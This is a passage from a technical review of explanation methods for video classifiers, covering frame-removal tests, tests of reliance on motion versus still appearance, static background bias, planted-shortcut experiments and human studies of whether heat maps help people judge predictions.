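The main objection to removal is that most networks can't accept a missing pixel or frame, so something has to take its place. A clip with black squares, blurred patches or repeated frames is unlike the clips the network saw in training, so a drop in the score may come from the lost evidence or from the strange input.

The four-pixel network shows how much the replacement can matter:

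| Replacement for the missing frame | Cost of removing frame 1 | Cost of removing frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, every pixel 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Dark grey, every pixel 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Copy of the other frame | −1.5 | 6 |

If a removed frame is replaced with a black one, the results show both frames supporting the class. If it is replaced with a copied frame, removing frame 1 raises the score from 6 to 7.5, and removing frame 2 reduces it to zero. All these results are correct, but each applies to a different altered clip.

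The replacement can reverse a comparison between attribution methods. For the four-pixel network, the z+ rule ranks the pixels 3, 2, 1, 4, while LRP with the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer ranks them 3, 4, 2, 1. The table gives the insertion and deletion AUC of each ranking, computed from the class score instead of a probability. Pixel values can range from 0 to 4, so mid-grey is 2.

| Replacement | Insertion, z+ | Insertion, bounded-pixel | Deletion, z+ | Deletion, bounded-pixel |
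|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.00 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Mid-grey | 4.63 | 5.88 | 4.38 | 3.13 |

The z+ rule performs best on both tests when the replacement is black, and the bounded-pixel rule performs best on both when it is mid-grey. The bounded-pixel rule assigns positive relevance to pixel 4 because it is dark. Replacing that pixel with black makes it even darker, so a test with black pixels can't show that its darkness supported the class.

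Researchers have tried several ways to make the altered clip less strange. Vasu and colleagues prefer blur to black or an average frame when hiding parts of a picture because it keeps the scene's broad colours and shapes. But blur also leaves some of the evidence in place, so a classifier that recognises football by the large green area could still do so. Uchiyama and colleagues tried filling the hidden area with values that match its surroundings, but they combined this with the gradient estimate because running the network on many random fills would have been too slow.

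Replacing a removed frame with a copy of a neighbouring one keeps every picture in the clip real. Wijayasingha measured how far different replacements shift the class probabilities, using a distance that is zero when nothing changes. On UCF101, the distance in units of 0.0001 was 3.6 for copying the previous frame (forward-fill), 4.2 for interpolating between neighbouring frames, 10.6 for black frames and 10.9 for average frames. On Something-Something V2, the figures were 107.6, 143.6, 189.7 and 187.4. Copying changed the probabilities least on both datasets, but its effect was about thirty times as large on Something-Something V2, where the order of events matters more.

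A small shift doesn't by itself show that a replacement is good, because leaving the frame in place would cause no shift at all. The ideal replacement removes all of a frame's information and disturbs nothing else, but a single distance can't separate those two effects. Wijayasingha rejects interpolation because it can restore the information that was removed. If a ball is on the left in one frame and on the right two frames later, a good interpolator can reconstruct the frame between them.

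Copied frames freeze the motion and then make it jump. Price and Damen cite earlier work in which duplicated frames made action classifiers respond in uncharacteristic ways. Shuffling the frames is no better because, as Vasu and colleagues note, it can create movements that never took place.

The remaining option is to remove content without replacing it. Price and Damen's small networks make this possible, though the values then describe a rebuilt model. If a network processes a clip as a sequence of patches, one can also leave patches out. This avoids artificial content, but the network receives a shorter sequence than it did in training, and parts of the scene that were further apart are now side by side.

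None of these answers fully removes the objection. A result is more convincing if it holds for two replacements that fail in different ways, such as blur and copied frames. If the results differ, the claim should include the replacement used, as in "the score falls when a copy of the previous frame replaces frame 7".

### Removal in video language models

Video language models answer written questions about a video, so a removal study can hide words as well as frames. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, computed Shapley values for frames and words in six of these models. They replaced frames with black and words with blank space, and recorded the model's score for the correct choice in multiple-choice questions.

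They also hid the whole video, the question or the answer choices at once. On 50 questions from EgoSchema, a dataset of first-person videos where guessing would get 20 per cent right, two of the stronger models did as follows:

| Model | Nothing hidden | Video hidden | Question hidden | Answer choices hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 72% | 46% | 76% | 14% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 70% | 44% | 64% | 22% |

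Both models scored well above chance without seeing the video, and hiding the question made little difference. LLaVA-Video gained 4 points without the question, but that is only two questions and may be due to chance. The 26-point drop without the video is less likely to be. Pollard and Wray conclude that these tests partly measure how well a model can tell a plausible answer from the alternatives.

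For VideoLLaMA3 on EgoSchema, the video accounted for 30 per cent of the total size of the Shapley values, the question for 14 per cent and the answer choices for 56 per cent. An average frame had far less influence than an average word. Pollard and Wray take this as evidence that the models undervalue video, but the comparison is biased against frames. The model received up to 180 frames, many nearly identical, and Shapley values split the credit among near-duplicates. A single word such as "hat" may have no substitute.

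*VADER* (2026), a method for reducing invented details in the answers of video language models, takes this redundancy into account. The method needs a version of the model with weakened visual evidence, and the paper argues that hiding or dropping random frames is not enough because neighbouring frames easily make up for the loss. *VADER* therefore keeps only the lowest-scoring patches of every frame at a layer inside the model, which weakens the evidence across the whole video.

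The values for individual frames also look noisy. Pollard and Wray sampled 5,000 combinations per question, a tiny fraction of those possible. In one example, frames with very similar content had quite different values. Their totals for the video, question and answers are probably more reliable than the ranking of single frames. Adding more wrong answers to each question raised the video's contribution and lowered that of the answer choices, so the totals still depend on the test format.

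## Tests of reliance on motion or still appearance

A relevance map may highlight the racket in a tennis clip, but it can't show whether the classifier used the racket's shape or its swing. A filter in a 3D network combines pixels from several frames in one weighted sum. An attribution method then divides the result among the pixels, without recording whether a pixel mattered because of its own value or because of how it differed from pixels in other frames.

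Two tiny networks show how complete this ambiguity can be. Take a clip of two frames, each with a left and a right pixel. A spot of brightness 4 moves from left to right, so L1 = 4 and R1 = 0 in frame 1, and L2 = 0 and R2 = 4 in frame 2. The networks compute

appearance network: f = L1 + R1 + L2 + R2 = 8

motion network: f = ReLU(L1 − R1 − L2 + R2) = 8

The appearance network adds up brightness, and the motion network responds to movement from left to right. The z+ rule and gradient times input produce the same map for both networks, assigning 4 to L1, 4 to R2 and 0 to the other pixels. But if the spot stays on the left in both frames, the appearance network still scores 8 while the motion network scores 0.

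Whether a classifier relies on motion or still appearance matters because it affects the conditions under which the classifier fails, as with the kitchen robot's "put-down plate". Vasu and colleagues add that a classifier relying on the plate's appearance may also respond wrongly to a flat lid, while one relying on the movement is more vulnerable to a new camera angle or frame rate. The remedies also differ, since pictures of more plates won't help a network that can't cope with a new angle.

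### Subtracting a frozen frame

Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, tried to separate the two by explaining each frame without its motion. They used C3D, trained further on UCF101, and followed these steps:

1. Compute a deep Taylor map for the 16-frame clip.
2. Repeat one frame until it fills a whole clip, and compute a map for the same class. Nothing moves in this clip, so its relevance must come from still appearance.
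3. Subtract the still map from that frame's part of the original map, and treat the remainder as the relevance of motion.
4. Do the same for the other frames.

This works for the two tiny networks. Freezing frame 1 leaves L1's relevance at 4 in the appearance network, so the remainder is 0. In the motion network, the frozen clip has no relevance, so the remainder is 4.

For a clip of pull-ups, the original map marked most of the scene. After the subtraction, the background, the metal frame and a video watermark were negative, while the man's head and torso stayed positive. The remainder was largest at the top and bottom of the movement, where he changed direction. In a clip of a tennis serve, the remainder highlighted the ball and the player's upper body.

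C3D no longer recognised the pull-ups once a frame was frozen. For four frozen frames it predicted "wall push-ups", "golf swing" and, twice, "clean and jerk", so the still maps explained a class that the network had not chosen. Some frozen frames also had more relevance for "pull-ups" than the same frames had in the moving clip, although the relevance from still appearance was supposed to be only part of that total. Hiley and colleagues therefore call the method an approximation. It also needs another map for every frame, so long clips require a lot of computation.

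### Keeping relevance that changes over time

A year later, *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (Hiley, Preece and colleagues, 2020) replaced the subtraction with a filter called selective relevance. The filter runs a Sobel operator, a standard edge detector, along the time axis of a finished relevance map. The operator gives a high value where relevance changes sharply between neighbouring frames. The filter keeps the relevance where this value exceeds a threshold and removes the rest.

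They filtered the map rather than the video to exclude irrelevant movement. In a jet-ski clip, the filtered deep Taylor map kept the jet ski but left out the surf and buoys, which were also moving. The filter needs no extra pass through the network and adds at most a millisecond.

One test measured what percentage of the pixels with positive relevance also had optical flow, meaning that they moved between frames. It covered 12,219 clips from 1,010 UCF101 videos. Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods in the table, multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

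| Method | Overlap with motion, original map | Overlap with motion, filtered map |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 28.2% | 36.1% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 42.9% | 45.8% |
| Guided backpropagation | 47.5% | not tested |

The filter works as designed, but overlap with motion doesn't show that a map is faithful to the classifier, because the measure compares the map only with the video. The optical flow itself, submitted as an explanation, would score 100 per cent for any classifier. Conversely, if a classifier recognises tennis by the lawn, a faithful map should overlap little with motion. Guided backpropagation had the highest overlap in the study, yet randomisation tests had already shown that its maps hardly depend on the upper layers' weights. Hiley and colleagues also distrusted guided backpropagation, because its relevant areas had only 2.8 per cent overlap with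 those of the deep Taylor maps.

Selective relevance also can't distinguish the two tiny networks, because it uses only the map and their maps are the same. Its filter can pass relevance that isn't due to motion, because when a network recognises a moving object purely by its appearance, the relevance still moves with the object.

Hiley and colleagues concluded that C3D relied mostly on context, partly because the filter kept only 10.5 per cent of the relevance in deep Taylor maps. But they set the threshold at four standard deviations, and in any set of numbers at most about 6 per cent can lie that far above the average. A threshold this strict makes motion look unimportant whatever the network does. They may well be right, but their conclusion needs evidence from experiments on the network.

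### Taking the motion out of a clip

One way to test reliance on motion is to repeat a single frame throughout a clip and measure how much accuracy falls. In *What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018), this reduced C3D's accuracy from 79 to 54 per cent on UCF101 and from 47 to 31 per cent on Kinetics.

Huang and colleagues argue that these drops exaggerate the importance of motion, for two reasons. C3D never received frozen clips in training, so it may fail because they are unfamiliar. And the one frame that remains may be a bad one, such as an empty stretch of ice in a skating clip. They dealt with each problem separately:

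- A second network, the generator, turns the single frame into a 16-frame clip with invented movement. They trained it without class labels, so that C3D's internal activations for the invented clip would match those for the real one.
- A selector tries different frames and keeps the one for which C3D is most confident. It considers each frame separately, so it can't use the video's real motion.

The generator alone cut the gap on UCF101 from 25 points to 9. With both the generator and the selector, the gap was 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics. For about 40 per cent of UCF101 classes and 35 per cent of Kinetics classes, C3D did almost as well from one frame as from the real clip. Motion mattered least for classes such as "walking with dog", and most for push-ups in UCF101 and juggling in Kinetics.

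C3D regained most of the accuracy it lost on frozen UCF101 clips once the clips looked more like normal video, even though they contained no more information about the real movement. This casts further doubt on the subtraction method, which fed frozen UCF101 clips to the same type of network. A map of a frozen clip may reflect the network's response to strange input as much as its use of still appearance.

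Huang and colleagues treat the 6 points as an upper limit on the contribution of motion. That is reasonable if the question is how much accuracy depends on the real movement. But C3D could still use motion heavily when it has some, even if that motion is largely predictable from a still. The generator can guess from a picture of someone in a push-up position roughly how the body will move, and C3D may then respond to the invented movement. Accuracy on push-ups did rise by 25 points with the researchers' two corrections.

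### Static and dynamic information inside the network

Instead of measuring accuracy, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, examined the units inside a network. They call information static if a single frame contains it, such as colour or texture, and dynamic if it takes several frames, such as movement or a flashing light. They made two kinds of video pair:

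- A dynamic pair consists of the same video in two artificial styles, which changes the colours and textures but keeps the movement.
- A static pair consists of the same video in one style with its frames shuffled in two ways, which keeps every picture but destroys the order.

A unit encodes static information if its activations for the two videos in a static pair are strongly correlated across many such pairs, and dynamic information if the same is true for dynamic pairs. For a whole layer, the method averages each type of correlation over the units, then uses a softmax to convert the two averages to shares, along with a third value of 1, the correlation for pairs of identical videos. Suppose the average correlation is 0.9 for static pairs and 0.3 for dynamic ones. The exponentials of 0.9, 0.3 and 1 are 2.46, 1.35 and 2.72, which add up to 6.53, so the static share is 2.46 ÷ 6.53 = 38 per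 cent and the dynamic share is 21 per cent.

The table gives the shares in the last layer of two networks. SlowOnly receives 8 widely spaced frames, and FastOnly receives 32 frames at closer intervals. These networks correspond to the two branches of SlowFast, a network that processes a video at two frame rates and combines the results. Diving48 is a dataset of 48 kinds of dive, which its creators designed so that still appearance would help little.

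| Training data | SlowOnly, static | SlowOnly, dynamic | FastOnly, static | FastOnly, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| Something-Something V2 | 30.7% | 28.2% | 21.9% | 31.6% |

Most networks in the study relied more on static than on dynamic information. Several 3D networks had about the same dynamic share as a 2D network with no filters across time. The fast branch of SlowFast was the main exception, and it had more dynamic units when trained with the slow branch than when trained alone.

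Surprisingly, networks trained on Diving48 were hardly more dynamic than those trained on Kinetics-400. Kowal and colleagues checked this by training and testing networks on shuffled frames. Shuffling reduced accuracy much more on Something-Something V2 than on Diving48 or Kinetics-400, so much of what distinguishes the dives must be available without frame order.

The percentages are softmax shares computed from correlations, not counts of units. As long as the correlations lie between 0 and 1, a share can only range from about 15 to 42 per cent, so a dynamic share of 21 per cent is near the bottom of the scale. In a separate count of individual units, SlowOnly trained on Kinetics-400 had no purely dynamic units, but some units encoded both motion and appearance.

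A larger limitation is that the method measures what a layer encodes, and the classifier may not use all of it. A few dynamic units with large weights could decide between two classes even if the layer also has hundreds of static units. Finding out what the prediction depends on requires changing the video and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Changed backgrounds and frozen people

*Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses two sets of altered videos to test whether a network relies on motion or still appearance. The first, SCUBA, places the people and moving objects from a video onto an unrelated photograph, a computer-generated picture or a pattern of stripes. The second, SCUFO, repeats a single frame of a SCUBA video. A network that classifies a SCUFO video correctly can't have used the original background or motion,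 so it must have used the still appearance of the foreground, such as a swimsuit or a guitar.

They tested TSM, a network that applies 2D filters to each frame but passes some features between neighbouring frames. The table gives its accuracy on Kinetics-400 after ordinary training and after two kinds of training meant to reduce static bias, FAME and StillMix. FAME pastes moving foregrounds onto other backgrounds. StillMix, their own method, trains a second network to recognise actions from single frames. It then blends the frames on which that network is most confident into unrelated training videos, so that those frames no longer predict the label.

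| Test | Ordinary training | FAME | StillMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Changed background (SCUBA) | 37.4% | 40.9% | 40.5% |
| Changed background, frozen (SCUFO) | 17.2% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Right when moving, wrong when frozen | 22.8% | 25.6% | 36.1% |

The values in the first row are nearly the same, so an ordinary test set wouldn't show how these networks differ. FAME helped when the background changed, but partly by making the network rely more on how the foreground looked. On UCF101, the ordinary TSM's accuracy fell from 94.6 per cent on the original videos to 25.6 per cent on SCUBA.

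Cutting and pasting leaves artefacts, so some of the loss may come from videos that look odd. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore had online workers check the Kinetics-400 SCUBA videos. The workers confirmed the action in 85 per cent of them, so the evidence of the action had mostly survived. But the 85 per cent isn't a fair benchmark for the network's 37 per cent, because the workers only had to say whether a video showed a given action, which is much easier than picking one of 400.

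Checking which wrong classes a network predicts is another way to rule out odd-looking input as the cause of its errors. The Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) makes this possible. It produces videos with only the background, only the person, or the person on a background from a different class, as *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) explains. If someone eats ice cream on a basketball court and the network predicts "playing basketball", the court is the likely reason. Odd-looking edges might cause errors, but they wouldn't make the errors match the background.

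In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) ran this test on several kinds of model. SlowOnly predicted the person's action in 11.7 per cent of the swapped videos and the background's action in 26.2 per cent. With 400 classes, a random guess would match the background 0.25 per cent of the time. The effect was strongest for distinctive settings. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, predicted "presenting weather forecast" for 89 per cent of the videos with a weather-studio background, but never predicted "playing clarinet" for videos with a background from that class.

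They also gave models five possible answers, including the person's action and the background's. SlowOnly chose the person's action in 36 per cent of cases and the background's in 55 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, a video language model, did somewhat better, at 40 and 49 per cent. The 78-billion-parameter version chose the person's action more often, in 46 per cent of cases, but still chose the background's in 48 per cent. Given more frames, the model chose the person's action more often and the background's less often. In a separate experiment, telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the person reduced background answers by 4.75 points, and the best of 20 automatically written prompts reduced them by 9.85.

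Background can help a network recognise actions. When Zhou and colleagues trained SlowOnly on cut-out people alone, it predicted the background's action in only 2 per cent of videos with swapped backgrounds, compared with 23 per cent for the original network. But its accuracy on ordinary Kinetics videos from 50 classes fell from 50 to 23 per cent. Networks that received both the full video and the cut-out person were slightly more accurate than the original on ordinary videos and depended a little less on the background.

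Swapping backgrounds separates the person from the surroundings but not motion from appearance, so a network could still do well on the HAT videos by recognising an apron. SCUFO addresses this by also freezing the foreground. Its results suggest that clothes and equipment account for a fair part of the accuracy that remains after the background is replaced.

### One mask for appearance and one for motion

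These experiments describe a network's habits over thousands of videos. To explain a single clip, Vasu and colleagues search for two masks at once, one over pixels and one over frames. Their main tests use kitchen videos and networks with two outputs, a noun such as "plate" and a verb such as "put down". The method works as follows:

1. The appearance mask M_a gives every pixel in every frame a value between 0 and 1. Pixels with low values are blurred: x_app = M_a·x + (1 − M_a)·blur(x).
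2. The motion mask M_m gives each frame one value. If the value is 0.5 or less, a copy of the nearest kept frame, with its blur, replaces the frame.
3. An optimiser adjusts both masks for 500 steps to keep the predicted noun and verb probable. Penalties discourage masks above a set size and stop the appearance mask from marking pixels in frames that the motion mask has dropped.

In a clip that TSM classified as "pour water", the motion mask kept only frames 3 and 6 of the eight, counting from 0. Copies of these filled the other six positions, so the network received frame 3 five times and then frame 6 three times. The appearance mask covered the tap, the pot and the hand.

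The test uses deletion curves, which track the noun's probability while hiding pixels and the verb's probability while freezing frames. A smaller area under a curve means that the hidden pixels or frozen frames mattered more. The table gives results for TSM on 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens. The two rival methods are Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the best mask of a fixed size, and the method of Li, Wang and colleagues from the section on removal. Both normally optimise a single mask, so Vasu and colleagues added a motion mask to each.

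| Method | Deletion area, appearance | Deletion area, motion | Pixels kept | Frames kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-mask method | 0.10 | 0.21 | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation with motion mask | 0.15 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues with motion mask | 0.20 | 0.62 | 70.2% | 89.8% |

A low deletion area alone can be misleading. Vasu and colleagues found that when the penalty on marking dropped frames was too weak, the masks collapsed to almost nothing and the deletion areas were close to zero, because the curve then starts from a clip that the network already can't recognise. This didn't happen on EPIC-Kitchens, where at least 97 per cent of the masked clips kept the original noun or verb. The result there is good evidence that the masks contain what the network needs, although the test somewhat favours the method because it hides pixels and frames in the same way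 as the search did.

The motion mask can help find verbs that the network recognises without motion. Vasu and colleagues took 200 clips from EGTEA Gaze+, another kitchen dataset, and grouped them by predicted verb. For "wash", the mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of 8, while TSM's confidence was about 90 per cent. The network may recognise washing from the sink and the running water.

They rightly present this as a hypothesis, since TSM classified only five clips as "wash". An average of 0.8 kept frames per clip means four in total, so at least one clip had none. When a clip has no kept frame to copy, the method fills each position from whichever nearby frame has the highest value, and the result may still contain movement. They suggest, but don't report, the direct test of showing TSM one repeated frame to see whether it still predicts "wash".

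There are three further limits:

- **The masks influence each other.** Ideally, the noun would determine the appearance mask and the verb the motion mask. At the end of the search, however, the verb's gradient on the appearance mask was typically 0.85 times as strong as the noun's. On the motion mask, the noun's gradient was typically 1.23 times as strong as the verb's. These ratios come from 200 clips.
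- **Frames can matter for their looks.** The motion mask shows which frames the verb needs, and a frame may be necessary because it is the only one with a clear view of the sink. A very small motion mask is evidence against reliance on motion, but a large one isn't proof of it.
- **The method works poorly where motion matters most.** Something-Something V2 has no separate nouns and verbs, so Vasu and colleagues instead push the motion mask towards frames with a lot of optical flow. With TSM, the frames it kept preserved the original prediction in only 13 per cent of clips. The mask's low deletion area on that dataset, 0.11, therefore means little.

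The optical-flow term brings back the problem of selective relevance, because it partly builds in the assumption that moving frames are important, so a user can't tell how much of the resulting mask comes from the network. In a trial on 50 clips, the motion mask's correlation with the amount of flow was 0.37 with the term and −0.21 without it.

### Named concepts instead of pixels

Even with a perfect pair of masks, the user still has to work out what the marked pixels and frames have in common. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) argues that an explanation should name the evidence instead. Its system, DANCE, explains a prediction with three kinds of concept: movements, objects and scenes. People find movements hard to put into words, so DANCE shows each one as a short sequence of stick figures.

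To build it, they took a trained video network and kept its weights fixed up to the last layer of features. They extracted body poses from the training videos, grouped similar sequences, and treated each group as a motion concept. A language model listed typical objects and places for each action, and a second model estimated how well each one matched a video. They then trained a new layer to predict these concepts from the features, and a linear classifier to predict the action from the concepts alone.

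The explanation gives each concept's contribution to the predicted class's score, calculated as the concept's activation times its weight for that class. If "lifting" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for "bench press", it adds 1 to the "bench press" score. For one bench-press clip, the main contributions were two movements, lowering and lifting, and the object "bench". Grad-CAM had marked the area around the barbell, which did not show whether the bar or its movement mattered.

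People can also correct a model by adjusting its named concepts, which they can't do with a heat map. DANCE had classified one cricket shot as table tennis because of the scene concept "table tennis club", and switching that concept off corrected the prediction. On UCF101 videos with SCUBA backgrounds, Lee and colleagues noticed that a relevant movement had zero weight for "volleyball spiking". Changing the weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and caused one new one.

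DANCE's accuracy was close to that of an ordinary classifier on the same features. It was 1.4 points higher on KTH and 0.3 higher on Penn Action, two datasets of human movement. It was 0.9 points lower on UCF101 and 2.8 lower on HAA-100, which has 100 fine-grained action classes.

DANCE explains its own new final layers rather than the original classifier's, which may have used the same features differently. Models with similar accuracy can rely on different evidence. For example, the two horse classifiers from PASCAL VOC were almost equally accurate, but only one relied on the source tag. If the original video classifier had relied on a watermark, DANCE would have no concept for it. The retrained model might stop using the watermark or use it through some other concept, and the explanation wouldn't reveal the original shortcut in either case. This is a serious drawback when auditing an existing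 model, though it may not matter to someone who is free to deploy the new one.

The concept names aren't guaranteed to be accurate either. DANCE learns to predict "lifting" from features that also contain the bench and the gym, so the concept could become active without any lifting. When Lee and colleagues reversed a video of a person bowing, DANCE changed its prediction to "burpee" because of movements that resembled standing up. This result is encouraging, but it is only one example. Running DANCE on frozen clips would be a more thorough check, because a concept that represents motion should be inactive when nothing moves.

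## Tests with planted shortcuts and with human readers

A relevance map is hard to check because usually nobody knows what the network relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They add an artificial mark to the training pictures of one class, confirm that the trained network depends on it, and then check whether an explanation reveals it. Other experiments measure what people conclude from explanations, because even an accurate map is of little use to someone who misreads it.

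### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut the user doesn't already suspect. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they gave one class a signal unrelated to the task: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, that class was the pre-puberty group.

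To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took pictures that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the marked class. They then added the signal and scored the network by the fraction of pictures that switched to that class, so 180 of 200 gives a score of 0.9. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

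They tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the picture. To score the maps, they used the similarity index SSIM in three comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the shortcut network's map of a picture with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
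- **Unknown signal:** the shortcut network's map of a picture without the signal, against a normal network's map of the same picture. A high score is bad, because the user would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** a normal network's map of a picture with the signal, against the shortcut network's map of that picture. A high score is bad, because the user might suspect a sound network.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

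| Signal and comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

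All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture. Guided backpropagation did best despite having failed the weight-randomisation tests, but it also had the highest false-alarm score. A method that marks anything with sharp edges would produce both results. The other methods had the same problem to a lesser degree. On tagged X-rays, maps from normal networks scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the ideal map, so they partly marked a tag that the network ignored. Clark and colleagues later found the same with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs.

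With the blur, the known-signal scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. An appendix lists higher scores, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Blur would be hard to identify even with a perfect map, because it has no outline and covers the whole background. A user who saw the background highlighted would probably conclude that the network uses the surroundings, and might never think of sharpness.

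### Known and unknown shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspects but don't reveal an unknown one. Their scores for unknown signals support this conclusion less clearly than the researchers suggest. For three of the four methods, the tag scores were 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ between the two kinds of network. But a user who has only one network can't make this comparison, and two normal networks trained from different starting weights might differ as much.

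The comparison also assumes that the user sees only pictures without the signal. In the hand X-rays, every pre-puberty picture in the training data carried the signal, so anyone who computed maps for those pictures could have noticed the tag. The user has to compute maps for the class linked to the shortcut, on pictures that contain it, which is easy when the shortcut is common and much harder when it affects one picture in a thousand.

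They also tested two other types of explanation. In TCAV, the user collects examples of a concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and the method measures how strongly a class score responds to that concept inside the network. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts such as the wrist, the results for the shortcut network were similar to those for a normal one. Software that proposes concepts by cutting pictures into segments isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples.

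Influence functions, the other type, rank the training pictures by how much each affects the network's error on a test picture. They can rank tagged training pictures near the top, but the user has to start from a tagged test picture and notice what the top pictures have in common.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain the necessary information even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 200 networks on small computer-drawn shapes, 100 with the shortcut and 100 without it. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to identify which kind of network produced each explanation from the remaining 30 of each.

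Using heat maps, the classifier was right in 80 per cent of cases for a square in the corner, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise spread over the whole picture, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For pictures of the marked class that did not contain the signal, it was right in 84, 90 and 86 per cent of cases. The shortcut therefore leaves traces in the maps even where there is nothing for a person to recognise.

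But this classifier was trained on 140 networks, each already known to have or lack the same shortcut. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has no such training set. The method would become useful for audits if a classifier trained on some shortcuts could recognise others.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the SSIM scores. In their trial, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal comparison, almost as high as ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues report scores near zero for pairs of random images, so the score evidently depends on how one computes SSIM or scales the maps.

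### Would people reject the network?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
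|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut network. People who had a warning and SmoothGrad maps rated it 3, one point below the normal network, but that rating didn't differ significantly from the 4 it got from people without an explanation.

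Among people who had no warning, all three types of explanation lowered the rating of the shortcut network from 4 to 3. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because 3 is only the middle of the scale. The drop is still a small step towards caution, and SmoothGrad and TCAV didn't lower the rating of the normal network. However, people who had a warning but no explanation rated the shortcut network above the normal one, so a one-point difference may mean little.

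The study didn't include LRP. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its answers for new pictures.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Many users want an explanation to help them decide whether to accept a particular prediction. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether explanations do this in 19 studies with a total of 950 people recruited online. They compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that have explanations built in. One adds up evidence from small regions, and the other two match parts of the picture to training examples.

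In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the right predictions but also 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions and 800 are right. At these rates, a user would accept 579 of the right predictions and 134 of the wrong ones. Of the accepted predictions, 81 per cent would be right, compared with 80 per cent if the user accepted everything.

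The other explanations did little better. People accepted between 54 and 63 per cent of the wrong predictions about birds. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

The second task reduces that bias by showing four possible classes for the same picture, each with its own map. Participants had to pick the correct class and say which class the network had predicted. The researchers hid the class names so that people couldn't use their own knowledge. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM.

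| Task | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, pick the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds, pick the network's prediction | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, pick the correct class | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, pick the network's prediction | 48.0% | 35.6% |

People could often tell which bird the network had predicted, even when the prediction was wrong, but they couldn't tell that it was wrong. The map for the predicted class probably looks more convincing than the others whether or not the prediction is right. That would explain why people did well at finding the correct class only when the network had predicted it.

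These results show that a sensible-looking map is a poor reason to accept a prediction. They don't show that Grad-CAM is unfaithful, because a faithful map of a wrong prediction shows the evidence that produced it, and that evidence may look sensible. Participants' confidence also had almost no correlation with how well the maps located the object.

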